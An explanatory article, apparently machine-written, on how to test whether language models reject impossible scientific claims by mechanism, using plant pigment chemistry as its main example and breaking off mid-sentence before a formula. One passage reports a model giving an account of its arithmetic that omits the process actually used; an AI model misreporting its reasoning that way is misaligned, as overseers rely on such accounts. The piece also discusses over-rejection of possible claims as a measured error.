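# Testing whether language models reject impossible scientific claims by reasoning from mechanisms

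## What it means to reject a claim on mechanistic grounds

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. People now use these models to check scientific hypotheses and experimental plans, which requires the models to reject some claims. Some of those claims are impossible because the system they describe lacks a part or step needed to produce the claimed effect. A model may reject such a claim because it has applied this fact about the system or because the claim sounds wrong, and its answer looks the same either way.

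Beetroot gets its red colour from pigments called betalains. The claim that the red comes from anthocyanins, a different family of pigments that colours many flowers and fruits, is false. Pucker and Khan (2026) explain in *Anthocyanins and betalains in evolution* that anthocyanins could not produce the red because the beet's lineage appears to lack an enzyme that the anthocyanin pathway needs, and mutations keep other genes in the pathway switched off.

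Two models could both reject the claim for different reasons. One, the pathway model, has learned which steps produce an anthocyanin and that a beet cannot complete them. The other, the recall model, has only read many times that beets contain betalains. A tester who sees only the two answers cannot tell which model gave which. The recall model's answer is also correct partly by luck, because the presence of betalains does not by itself rule out anthocyanins in the same root.

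### Mechanism, constraint and surface plausibility

Philosophers of science have defined mechanisms in various ways, but many now accept the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), in which a mechanism is a set of parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. The mechanism need not run regularly or serve a purpose. For testing purposes, a mechanism is the parts, and the steps between them, that produce an effect. For a pigment, these are the enzymes, the order in which they act and the genes that switch them on.

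A mechanism is always the mechanism of a particular effect, so finding most of its parts does not show that the effect occurs. For example, betalain plants still carry and even use some genes of the anthocyanin pathway, because the same genes do other jobs. Researchers who find those genes active sometimes conclude that the plant makes anthocyanins, although that requires the complete pathway. Pucker and Khan count this among the recurring errors in the field.

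A mechanistic constraint is a limit on what can happen that follows from how a mechanism works or from a part it lacks. Ross (2023), in *Causal Constraints in the Life and Social Sciences*, gives the example of a blood clot that forms in a large leg vein and can lodge in the lung but not in the liver, because the leg veins lead to the lung. The layout of the vessels limits where a blockage can occur, but whether one occurs depends on the clot.

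Ross contrasts this with a mother who cannot divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children, which is arithmetically impossible however the world is arranged. The vessels, though hard to change, could have run elsewhere, and then a different outcome would have been possible. This difference matters for testing because a tester can describe a body with other vessels, or a plant with other enzymes, and ask the model again, whereas it is unclear what a model should do when told to suppose that 23 is divisible by three.

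The beetroot constraint can be changed. Pucker and Brockington (2022), in *The evidence for anthocyanins in the betalain-pigmented genus Hylocereus is weak*, point out that genetic engineering can combine both pigments in one plant. No physical law rules out the combination, so "impossible" here means "impossible in an unmodified beet, given how its lineage has evolved".

Surface plausibility is how likely a claim looks from its wording, its topic and how often similar statements occur in text. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether an event is possible from how typical it is and how closely related the words describing it are, which both contribute to surface plausibility. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest" describes an odd but possible event. Replacing "guest" with "medication" keeps the sentence closer to its topic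 but makes the event impossible.

The beetroot claim sounds very plausible because it links a red vegetable to pigments well known for being red, and because it has appeared in print. Pucker and Khan list peer-reviewed studies from 2009 to 2026 that report anthocyanins in betalain plants without adequate evidence, and other researchers still often cite retracted reports of this kind. A model that relied on what the literature repeats could easily have picked up the false claim.

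### Four kinds of bad claim

A claim can be false but still possible. "This orange carrot gets its colour from anthocyanins" is false because the orange comes from carotenoids, but carrots can make anthocyanins, as the purple varieties show. "The next clover leaf you pick will have five leaflets" is improbable, which means it will very likely turn out false even though nothing prevents it. The beetroot claim is impossible under the conditions just given. "Beetroot gets its red from the number five" is meaningless, at least if taken literally, because a number is not the sort of thing that could colour a root, and there is no mechanism to examine.

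Philosophers dispute whether sentences like the last one are meaningless. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, prefer the word "inconceivable" and note that, according to one prominent theory, such sentences are meaningful. Either way, a model can reject them without knowing anything about plants, so they make poor test items.

Hu and colleagues tested how well people distinguish probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. They wrote 70 phrases such as "chilling a drink using" and gave each an ending of each kind, in this case ice, snow, fire and yesterday. They then asked 149 people to sort the completed phrases. The answers matched the intended category in 96% of trials for the probable phrases and 83% for the inconceivable ones, but in only 63% for the impossible and 55% for the improbable. People called 12% of the impossible phrases improbable and 24% nonsense.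 When 50 people rated how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100, the impossible events averaged 5.0 and the inconceivable ones 4.2, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the items. This set counts "washing your hair with a rainbow" as impossible, but one could fairly call it nonsense. Intuition is too unreliable even for these everyday events, and it is unlikely to do better on enzymes. An impossible claim in a scientific test therefore needs a written constraint that it breaks.

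### How a model arrives at a verdict

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities reflect the text the model learned from and its later training to answer questions. If a tester asks for only "possible" or "impossible", the verdict is in effect whichever word gets the higher probability.

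Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning becomes part of the text on which the final answer depends. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can help. A single pass through the network allows only a fixed depth of computation, but written intermediate steps let the model continue for as long as the problem requires, with each step building on the last.

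This procedure does not force the model to reason from the mechanism. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish near-verbatim memory, learned association and step-by-step search, and note that all three can produce a correct answer. A model might reject the beetroot claim by recalling that beets contain betalains, by applying a rule that plants with betalains do not make anthocyanins, or by tracing the pathway, finding the step that a beet cannot carry out and concluding that it makes no anthocyanin.

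This ambiguity arises in practice. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored the author's birthplace, or it may have guessed from a Swedish-sounding name. They re-examined 1,209 correct completions by the model GPT-2 XL that earlier researchers had treated as recalled facts. They judged that 510 probably rested on such shortcuts, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorized. GPT-2 XL is tiny by present standards and these proportions will not carry over to current models, but the problem remains. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that language models still often skip the intermediate steps and go from question to answer by direct association.

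A model's written reasoning is useful evidence of how it reached a verdict, but it can omit the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying, and did not mention the table. Similarly, a model could reject a claim because of an association and then write a fluent paragraph about a missing enzyme. Correct reasoning can also accompany a wrong answer, and *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) reports such cases. It therefore makes sense to score the verdict and the explanation separately.

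### What would count as using the constraint

A single answer is ambiguous, so the evidence has to come from how answers change. If the constraint changes while the wording of the claim stays fixed, the verdict should change accordingly. For example, the claim could always be "Anthocyanins contribute to the red of this root", with only the description of the plant differing.

| How the model gets its verdict | Ordinary beet | Little-known plant, described as having betalains and lacking the same enzyme | Beet engineered to have a complete, working anthocyanin pathway |
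|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls that beets contain betalains | Rejects | Guesses | Rejects |
| Applies the rule that betalain plants make no anthocyanins | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Traces the pathway | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

A model can answer correctly about the ordinary beet by using a stored fact, a rule, or the reason behind the rule, so that case doesn't show which one it used. A model that has only a stored fact about beets should fail on the little-known plant, and one that knows the rule but not the reason for it should fail on the engineered beet.

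Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, apply the same idea to everyday advice. Someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. "Drive" is right because the car has to be there, but a model that always favours driving in such questions would also get it right. If the errand changes to buying a gift card at the car wash, the car is no longer needed and "drive" becomes the wrong answer. The model's answers show that this constraint affects its choice only if they change with the errand.

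The criterion needs a control because a model might change its verdict in response to any edit. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes the expected pattern for mathematical questions. If a model reasons, its answer should change after a small edit that alters the question's meaning, but not after a paraphrase. A model that has memorized the question may repeat the old answer after the edit and fail on the paraphrase.

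Passing such a test does not show what happens inside the model. A model could have learned the betalain rule with a list of exceptions that includes genetic engineering, and it would then fill in the bottom row of the table without tracing the mechanism. Testing more varied changes makes that explanation less likely but cannot rule it out. Li and colleagues therefore make no claim about internal computation. When they call an answer right for the wrong reason, they mean that it stops being correct when the constraint is removed.

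### Two errors, and how to count them

A model that judges claims can go wrong by accepting an impossible one or by rejecting a possible one. The second error, over-rejection, is easy to miss, because a test made up only of impossible claims gives full marks to a model that rejects everything. Balanced accuracy corrects for this. It is the average of two shares:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of impossible claims rejected} + \text{share of possible claims accepted})$$

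A model that rejects everything scores ½(1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as a coin toss, however many impossible claims the test contains. (Selectivity, the difference between the two rejection rates, carries the same information on another scale.)

In 100 scenarios like the car wash, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 respected the constraint almost every time it applied, but also acted as if it applied in 18% of trials where it did not. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 0.91, whereas testing only cases where the constraint applied would have given an almost perfect score.

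Balanced accuracy is calculated from the model's verdicts. Testers can often use a finer measurement as a rejection score, such as the probability the model gives to the word "impossible" or the share of repeated runs in which it rejects the claim. They can then choose how high the score must be to count as a rejection. Suppose four impossible claims get scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and four possible claims get 0.75, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10.

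| Reject if the score is above | Impossible claims rejected | Possible claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.625 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.50 |

Lowering the cut-off rejects more impossible claims but also more possible ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with mistaken rejections on the horizontal axis, correct rejections on the vertical axis and a point for every cut-off. The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarizes it as the chance that a randomly chosen impossible claim has a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen possible one, with ties counting as half. Here there are 4 × 4 = 16 such comparisons. The impossible claim scores higher in 13 of them and lower in three, twice against the possible claim at 0.75 and once against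 the one at 0.45, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Uninformative scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC and balanced accuracy can disagree sharply. A model that ranks every impossible claim above every possible one has an AUROC of 1, but if its cut-off is so low that it rejects every claim, its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Neither measure depends on why the model rejects a claim. If the impossible claims in a test also sound stranger than the possible ones, a model that responds only to surface plausibility will do well on both measures.

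## Writing down a constraint, with plant pigments as the example

"Beets contain betalains, so they make no anthocyanins" is true but too vague to build a test on. It doesn't specify which step fails, which other plants it covers or what observation would refute it. A tester with only this sentence cannot tell whether a similar claim about a carnation, or about a beet with one added gene, is also impossible. Biologists have worked out most of these details for the two pigments but still disagree about some, so the case is good practice for writing down a constraint.

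### The two pathways

Both pigments begin with amino acids that all plants have. Anthocyanins begin with phenylalanine, which the plant turns into a compound called coumaroyl-CoA. Choudhary, Hagedorn and Pucker (2026), in *Out of the blue*, describe what follows. One enzyme joins a molecule of coumaroyl-CoA to three of malonyl-CoA, and two more reshape the product into a dihydroflavonol. From here the plant can make other compounds, or it can continue to anthocyanins in four steps:

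1. Dihydroflavonol reductase (DFR) makes a colourless leucoanthocyanidin.
2. Anthocyanidin synthase (ANS) converts this into a short-lived intermediate.
3. Anthocyanin-related glutathione S-transferase (arGST) removes water from the intermediate, which gives a coloured anthocyanidin.
4. Another enzyme attaches a sugar. The result is a stable anthocyanin, which the cell stores in its vacuole.

Plants make betalains from tyrosine. One enzyme converts it to L-DOPA, and a second converts L-DOPA to betalamic acid, the part that gives every betalain its colour. Betalamic acid then combines with a relative of L-DOPA to form the red-violet pigments of beetroot, or with an amino acid to form yellow ones.

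The engineered plants with both pigments show that neither pathway stops the other from working. *The report of anthocyanins in the betalain-pigmented genus Hylocereus* (Pucker, Singh and colleagues, 2021) mentions one such plant, a tomato engineered to make betalains. The rule's usual name, "mutual exclusion", is therefore a little misleading.

### What betalain plants lack

In *Multiple mechanisms explain loss of anthocyanins from betalain‐pigmented Caryophyllales*, Pucker, Walker‐Hale and colleagues (2023) searched genetic data from 357 species for the genes of the anthocyanin pathway. All the species belong to the Caryophyllales, the order that includes beets, cacti and carnations. They found most of the genes in betalain plants too, but they found the arGST gene only in plants from 9 of 14 families that make anthocyanins and in none of 17 families that make betalains.

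Most of these data were transcriptomes, which record only the genes active in the sampled tissue, so a silent gene looks the same as a missing one. Two further results make a real loss more likely. If the betalain families had the gene and the search missed it as often as it did in other families, the chance of missing it in all 17 would be below 0.001. The gene is also absent from the well-assembled genomes of beet, the common ice plant and the saguaro cactus.

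The second defect is in regulation. Plants that make anthocyanins switch on the DFR and ANS genes with a group of proteins that includes a MYB protein. In beet, this MYB protein can no longer bind its usual partners and now switches on betalain genes instead. Other betalain lineages have lost that MYB gene but keep a related copy with similar changes.

The evidence that betalain plants have lost ANS is weaker than for the other losses, though some accounts include it. The four o'clock flower, a betalain plant, produces a shortened ANS that does not work. But Pucker and colleagues found full-length copies of the ANS gene in the same species and in most other betalain plants, so a constraint that relies on ANS being missing would be wrong for most of them.

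Sakuta, Tanaka and colleagues (2021), in *Anthocyanin synthesis potential in betalain-producing Caryophyllales plants*, tried to restore the missing parts of the anthocyanin pathway by shooting genes into the yellow petals of a cactus. Red cells appeared within three days when they used DFR and ANS genes from spinach and an arGST gene from petunia, but not when they left out the petunia gene. The red cells turned blue in ammonia, as anthocyanins do and betalains do not. The researchers then replaced the spinach genes with regulatory genes from thale cress, which should switch on the cactus's own DFR and ANS, and again got red cells only when they included the petunia gene. Switching the pathway on was not enough by itself, so a tester who later restores the pathway by stipulation should restore both the enzyme and its regulation.

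Sakuta and colleagues followed the usual view that the petunia enzyme carries anthocyanins into storage. In 2023, *The catalytic role of glutathione transferases in heterologous anthocyanin biosynthesis* showed that enzymes of this kind carry out step 3 themselves. Adding them to yeast that already had the rest of the pathway raised anthocyanin production more than 35-fold, which implies that the yeast made a little without them. A careful constraint should therefore rule out enough anthocyanin to colour the root but allow a trace.

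### Why active genes do not prove a working pathway

Betalain plants still use DFR and ANS because the two genes also help make proanthocyanidins, the tannins of the seed coat. We would therefore expect both genes to be active in a spinach seed whether or not spinach can make anthocyanins. Four o'clock flowers even express genes for the whole anthocyanin pathway, as biologists understood it before 2023, but contain no anthocyanins.

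This gives a test-writer a useful false argument: "the plant expresses most of the anthocyanin genes, so it makes anthocyanins".

A smaller problem is that some genes and enzymes have more than one name. Papers call the arGST gene *TT19* in thale cress and *AN9* in petunia, and many use LDOX for ANS. An answer key that accepts only one name will mark correct explanations as wrong.

### Scope and exceptions

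Betalains occur only in some families of the Caryophyllales. *Molecular Control of Flower Colour Change in Angiosperms*, a 2025 review, counts 38 families in the order and 17 that accumulate betalains; Pucker and Khan give around 18. The carnation family makes anthocyanins, so the carnation pairs well with the beet when a tester writes matched possible claims.

The mechanism behind the betalain rule also applies to plants that the rule doesn't cover. Choudhary and colleagues examined 183 species of the cucumber family, which has no betalains. Nearly all of them lacked DFR, ANS, arGST and the MYB genes that activate anthocyanin production. "Watermelon owes its red to anthocyanins" is therefore false for much the same reason as the beetroot claim, but someone who knows only that betalain plants make no anthocyanins has no grounds to reject it.

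The opposite danger is ruling out something that exists. Grasses have lost the *TT19* type of arGST but still make anthocyanins, because a different enzyme does the same job. *Almost 200 years of anthocyanin research*, a 2026 review, notes that the maize and petunia enzymes have little sequence in common, but each appears able to replace the other. The rule "No *TT19* gene, so no anthocyanins" would therefore wrongly rule out purple maize. The constraint has to name the missing function, an enzyme that can carry out step 3, rather than a particular gene.

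### Knowing the rule and knowing the mechanism

Botanists were discussing the rule in print by the 1960s, long before they could explain it, and it held for decades while the explanation kept changing. In 2015 *Lineage-specific gene radiations underlie the evolution of novel betalain pigmentation in Caryophyllales* attributed the absence of anthocyanins to gene regulation. In 2021 Pucker and colleagues called the molecular basis "unclear" and wrote that betalain plants seemed to have kept every gene for the enzymes needed to make anthocyanins. In 2023 the survey of 357 species, again with Pucker as first author, reported that one of those genes was gone. In 2026 Pucker and Khan gave the missing enzyme and the altered MYB gene as reasons for the rule.

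A tester can use this history to write two separate knowledge checks. The first is whether plants that make betalains also make anthocyanins, and the second is which step of the anthocyanin pathway a beet cannot carry out. A model could pass only the first, as any expert would have in 2021.

The answer key also needs a date. An answer that cites inactive DFR and ANS genes gives the explanation from 2021, which is incomplete but not foolish. Scoring it the same as an answer that invents an enzyme would discard information about what the model has learned.

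### The dragon fruit dispute

Dragon fruit, or pitaya, grows on a cactus, and the red varieties contain betalains. In 2020 two research teams reported anthocyanins in the fruit as well. Fan, Sun and colleagues withdrew the first report in *Retraction Note* (2021).

Fan and colleagues compared red, white and pink flesh, identified five anthocyanins and concluded that their results refuted mutual exclusion. In their rebuttal, Pucker, Singh and colleagues pointed out that the analysis had detected 443 compounds in the fruit but no betalains, although many earlier studies had found plenty. Fan's paper showed no comparison with reference samples of the five anthocyanins, and its data showed the highest total anthocyanin content in the white flesh. When the critics reassembled the genetic data, they found no true DFR sequence in the red species and almost no ANS activity in any of the three fruits.

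The retraction came out in May 2021, about a month before the rebuttal, and gives a narrower reason. Fan and colleagues explain that a sequencing company wrongly pooled samples from different species, which made the gene data incorrect. They announce a revised manuscript but don't address the identity of the pigments. Someone who reads only the notice could reasonably think that the anthocyanin finding was still valid.

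The second report, *Combined Transcriptome and Metabolome analysis of Pitaya fruit* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020), attributed the red colour mainly to betalains but also reported anthocyanins. Two rebuttals followed in November 2022. Pucker and Brockington summed the anthocyanin signals in the team's data and got about 631,000 units for red pulp, 786,000 for green peel and 798,000 for yellow peel. If anthocyanins at that level made the pulp red, the green and yellow peels should be red too. The figures also rested on one sample per variety, and DFR and ANS were barely active.

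In *The reported colour formation mechanism in pitaya fruit*, Khan (2022) questioned the whole chemical analysis. The analysis had found betalains in white pulp, where earlier studies had found none. It also reported about ten times more anthocyanin in red peel than in red pulp, but no significant difference in ANS activity. If the analysis was wrong about the expected pigments, it is poor evidence for an unexpected one.

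The idea still appears in papers published after these criticisms. *Comparative transcriptomic profiling in the pulp and peel of pitaya fruit* (2022) repeats as background that earlier reports linked both pigments to the fruit's purple-red colour. Other researchers still cite the disputed pitaya reports, which Pucker and Khan describe as retracted or undergoing retraction. However, the more recent *Molecular mechanism of pitaya peel color formation* (2026) names betalains as the main cause of red peel.

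Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim about purslane, another betalain plant, in *Integrated metabolome and transcriptome analysis provides insights into anthocyanin biosynthesis*. They state the exclusion rule and acknowledge that purslane has no *TT19* gene, but still report three anthocyanins. They suggest that a related gene takes over anthocyanin transport. This is worth testing, because the grasses show that a substitute enzyme is possible. But the paper's evidence is a correlation between the gene's activity and anthocyanin content, and a substitute carrier would not explain how purslane gets through step 3.

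### What evidence would settle it

Colour measurements cannot distinguish anthocyanins from betalains, because both pigments absorb light of around 530 nanometres. As a simple first check, Pucker and Khan recommend adding a little sodium hydroxide, which turns an anthocyanin extract blue and a betalain extract yellow or brown. Adding acid then restores the original colour immediately only if the pigment is an anthocyanin.

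For a claim that both pigments occur together naturally, they ask for much more. Researchers should separate the compounds by liquid chromatography, break them up in a mass spectrometer and compare them with reference samples. They should measure the amounts, since modern instruments can detect traces far too small to colour anything. They should also find transcripts for every step of the pathway, though these only support the chemical evidence. Finally, they should describe the procedure so that others can repeat it, and deposit the data in a public repository.

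These standards explain why the case suits a test of language models. Much of the text that links anthocyanins to betalain plants is in titles, abstracts and background sentences, while the reasons for doubt are in technical rebuttals. None of these works measures how often each view appears in print, so the false claim may well be in the minority, but it appears often enough that a tester cannot take a claim's familiarity as evidence that it is true.

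### A template for constraints

The details so far fit into five fields, which a tester should fill in before writing any claims.

| Field | Entry for beetroot, as of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rule | A beet does not make enough anthocyanin to colour its root |
| Mechanism | It appears to have no enzyme for step 3, and its altered MYB protein does not switch on the late anthocyanin genes |
| Scope | Unmodified beets; the same reasoning extends to other betalain-producing Caryophyllales |
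| Exceptions | Plants engineered to have a complete, active pathway; traces too small to see |
| Overturning evidence | Anthocyanins matched to reference compounds, in amounts that could colour the root, with transcripts for every step |

The last field is the easiest to skip and probably the most useful. If a tester cannot name any observation that would count against a constraint, either the constraint is a theorem or the tester does not yet understand it well enough to grade answers about it.

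### How strong a constraint is

Constraints differ in what would have to change before the claim they rule out could be true. The strongest follow from logic or mathematics. Suppose a program must sort five items and can learn their order only by comparing two at a time. The items can start in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Six comparisons with two possible outcomes each give at most 2⁶ = 64 sets of results, so the program cannot tell some orders apart. No program can therefore always sort five items in six comparisons, and no discovery about the world will change that.

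Physical laws come next. They rest on observation, but on so much of it that a claimed violation is almost certainly a mistake. An engine that takes in heat *Q* at 600 kelvin takes in entropy *Q*/600 with it. The second law of thermodynamics requires the engine to pass on at least as much entropy to its surroundings. If those are at 300 kelvin, this means at least *Q*/2 of waste heat:

$$\text{maximum efficiency} = 1 - \frac{300}{600} = 0.5$$

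A claim of 60% efficiency between these temperatures is therefore impossible, however good the engineering.

The beetroot constraint belongs to a weaker grade, evolved absence, in which an organism lacks a part it could have had. The resistance of *Mycoplasma* bacteria to penicillin belongs to the same grade, because penicillin blocks the enzymes that cross-link the bacterial cell wall and *Mycoplasma* has no cell wall. A patient with *Mycoplasma* pneumonia may still recover while taking penicillin, because the infection often clears up without treatment.

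The weakest grade is the current technical limit. Radiocarbon dating measures how much carbon-14 remains in a sample, and half of it decays every 5,730 years. After 100,000 years, or about 17.5 half-lives, roughly one part in 180,000 is left. Contamination with 0.1% modern carbon would add about 180 times as much carbon-14 as remains. Laboratories can therefore date material only up to about 50,000 years old. Older samples still contain some of their original carbon-14, though, so better cleaning and measurement could move the limit.

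| | Computer science | Physics | Microbiology | Archaeology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | No program can always sort five items in six pairwise comparisons | No engine running between 600 K and 300 K turns over half its heat into work | Penicillin does not stop *Mycoplasma* from growing | Radiocarbon cannot date a 100,000-year-old bone |
| Mechanism | 64 sets of results cannot distinguish 120 orders | The engine must pass on entropy as waste heat | The drug's target, cell-wall construction, is missing | Contamination swamps the remaining carbon-14 |
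| Scope | All starting orders allowed; comparisons are the only information | Engines that work in cycles and exchange heat only at these temperatures | Natural strains, at doses used in treatment | Present methods |
| Exceptions | Programs that read the values directly | Fuel cells, which are not heat engines | Drugs with another target, such as doxycycline | Other dating methods, such as uranium-series dating |
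| Overturning evidence | An error in the proof | Repeatable measurements of all heat and work over full cycles | Penicillin halting growth in a pure culture, with the dose checked | Correct blind dating of bones of known age |

Most of the exceptions in the table also describe a change that makes a similar claim possible. The tester will need these claims to catch over-rejection.

### When "impossible" is too strong

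A biologist might object that nobody can call an evolved absence impossible. Khan, while rebutting Zhou and colleagues, allows that some plants may accumulate both pigments, and Pucker and colleagues say in the abstract of the 2021 rebuttal that they are open to the idea. The 357 species are a sample, and an unexamined cactus could have kept its arGST or acquired a substitute.

The objection is right about the plants, but a plant with no way to carry out step 3 still cannot make enough anthocyanin to colour itself. The doubt is whether a particular plant really has no way to do it, and a tester can address this in the wording of the prompt. If the prompt states that the plant lacks the enzyme and has no substitute, "impossible" is the right verdict. A model should also reject a claim about an ordinary beet that offers no new evidence, and an explanation that adds "in an unmodified beet, as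 far as anyone knows" deserves full marks.

A model should treat a report of a new measurement differently. Suppose researchers say they have found anthocyanins in a little-studied cactus because its extract absorbs light at 530 nanometres. The model should answer that betalains would give the same reading, and ask for the chemical identification that Pucker and Khan describe. It should not reply that betalain plants never make anthocyanins, because this kind of observation could overturn that rule. If the report already included the identification, the amounts and the transcripts, the model would be wrong to reject it outright.

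The amount of evidence a model should ask for depends on the grade. For the sorting claim, it should look for a flaw in the argument or a hidden change to the rules, since no experiment could help. For an engine said to beat the thermodynamic limit, it should suspect an unmeasured source of energy. It should be more cautious about rejecting a claim to have passed a technical limit, because the limit may have moved after the model's training data ended.

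## Telling impossible sentences from unlikely ones

Once a constraint is written down, the easiest way to test a model without asking it any questions is to compare the probabilities it gives to two sentences that differ in one word, one possible and one impossible. This works even on base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained further to answer questions. Some striking evidence that language models confuse the impossible with the unlikely comes from this method, so it matters what these probabilities measure.

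### How a sentence gets a probability

Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens, each based on the tokens before it, gives the probability of the whole sentence. The product is tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

$$\log P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

The same number with its sign reversed is the sentence's surprisal. Less probable sentences have higher surprisal.

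Consider "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the same sentence ending in "brake". The first nine words are identical and add the same amount to both totals, so only the last word and the full stop can make a difference. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the sums might look like this:

| | Ending in "explorer" | Ending in "brake" |
|---|---|---|
| First nine words | −24.0 | −24.0 |
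| Last word | log 0.00001 = −11.5 | log 0.00004 = −10.1 |
| Full stop | log 0.5 = −0.7 | log 0.4 = −0.9 |
| Total | −36.2 | −35.0 |

The model assigns the "brake" sentence about three times the probability of the "explorer" sentence. This is wrong, because an explorer could conceivably hand out a parking ticket, whereas a brake could not. The full stop is included because without it "brake" might be the start of a sensible phrase, such as "brake inspector". A model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it assigns the possible sentence the higher probability, and guessing gives 50%.

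### When a related word wins

Many earlier tests compared a typical event with an absurd one. If a model gives "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor" a higher probability than the same sentence with "stamp" in place of "doctor", that could be because doctors can discover things, because they typically do, or because the word "doctor" goes with "disease". Michaelov and colleagues separated these explanations by giving each English sentence five endings. They tested 40 base models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns), including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5.

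| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Accuracy, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor (typical, related) | Stamp (unrelated) | 95.5–100% |
| Doctor (typical, related) | Medication (related) | 85.8–98.1% |
| Patient (atypical, related) | Stamp (unrelated) | 87.1–98.7% |
| Patient (atypical, related) | Medication (related) | 69.0–79.4% |
| Guest (atypical, unrelated) | Stamp (unrelated) | 68.4–84.5% |
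| Guest (atypical, unrelated) | Medication (related) | 16.8–42.6% |

The parking-ticket pair belongs in the last row, where every model scored below chance. The 25 models tested on similar Mandarin sentences scored between 22.4% and 50.0%.

Scores this far below 50% mean that something made the impossible word more probable, and that was probably relatedness. Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.0% in the last row but 79.4% in the row above, where the impossible word was unrelated too. The higher score also suggests that the probabilities depend partly on whether a sentence is possible, or at least on the difference between living and lifeless things, though less than on relatedness.

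When Michaelov and colleagues analysed the English pairs one by one, relatedness, typicality and the frequency of the two critical words each affected accuracy. A tester who ignores word frequency could mistake the effect of a rare word for the effect of an impossible event.

Larger models did not fix the problem. In ten Pythia models, a family built for studying the effects of size and training, accuracy on the other comparisons generally improved over training. Accuracy on the last comparison never rose above chance, and the larger models, if anything, got worse. Gemma 2 9B had the lowest score of all, at 16.8%, while the older Gemma 7B scored 41.3%. The researchers warn that more training data may worsen the effect. Their warning concerns the probabilities models assign to sentences, not how a model would answer if asked whether a brake can issue a parking ticket.

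### Why a low probability is not a verdict

The probability a language model assigns to a sentence estimates how likely someone is to write it. People mostly write about things worth mentioning, and they also make mistakes and write fiction. Neither parking-ticket sentence is likely to appear anywhere, and a good predictor of text would not obviously assign a higher probability to the possible one.

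The same difficulty arises with grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat a sentence's probability as depending on both how likely its message is and whether the writer expresses it correctly. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people rarely write about several moons. We therefore can't expect a single probability cut-off to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues instead compare two sentences with nearly the same message, so that the probability of the message roughly cancels out.

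That solution is only partly available here. "The moon emerge" is a botched way of saying "The moon emerges", so both sentences have the same message, but a ticket from a brake is a different event from a ticket from an explorer. Pairing can equalize length, topic and word frequency, but not the message, because the message is what makes one sentence possible and the other impossible.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, are more sceptical and reject probability differences as evidence of grammatical knowledge. In their tests, sentences with odd meanings had higher surprisal than ungrammatical ones, and sentences that were just odd things to say had about the same surprisal as ungrammatical ones. Both teams' positions on grammar are compatible with the view that a low probability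 doesn't show what is wrong with a sentence.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman got a more encouraging result with their phrases about chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or yesterday. In their third experiment, which tested language models instead of people, average surprisal rose in the expected order, from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable. They estimated that phrases of the four kinds occur about equally often in large collections of text, so the models could not simply have relied on how often they had seen each kind. This doesn't contradict the parking-ticket result, because the phrases were not designed to set relatedness against possibility.

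Comparing the three experiments also casts doubt on whether string probability measures how likely an event is. People rated the impossible and inconceivable events as almost equally unlikely, yet the models gave the inconceivable phrases lower probabilities. The difference presumably reflects how strangely the words fit together. This may be useful for recognizing nonsense, but impossible scientific claims seldom contain such odd combinations of words.

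A newer study, *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026), suggests that simple pairs have become too easy. Every model tested gave every plausible sentence a higher probability than its minimally different implausible counterpart. The models did less well when the researchers added a context that made the implausible sentence appropriate and checked whether its probability rose. An unusual protagonist raised the probability more often than an unrealistic scenario did. This matters for a test that describes a beet with a repaired pigment pathway, because the test depends on the model responding to the description.

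### Finding the distinction inside a model

A model could represent an event as impossible without this affecting the probability it assigns to the sentence. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for such a signal in the model's activations, the vectors (long lists of numbers) that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer.

They used sentences based on Hu, Sosa and Ullman's phrases. For each pair, such as cooling a drink with snow and cooling it with fire, they recorded the vector *h* at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. They subtracted one vector from the other and averaged the differences over all *n* pairs:

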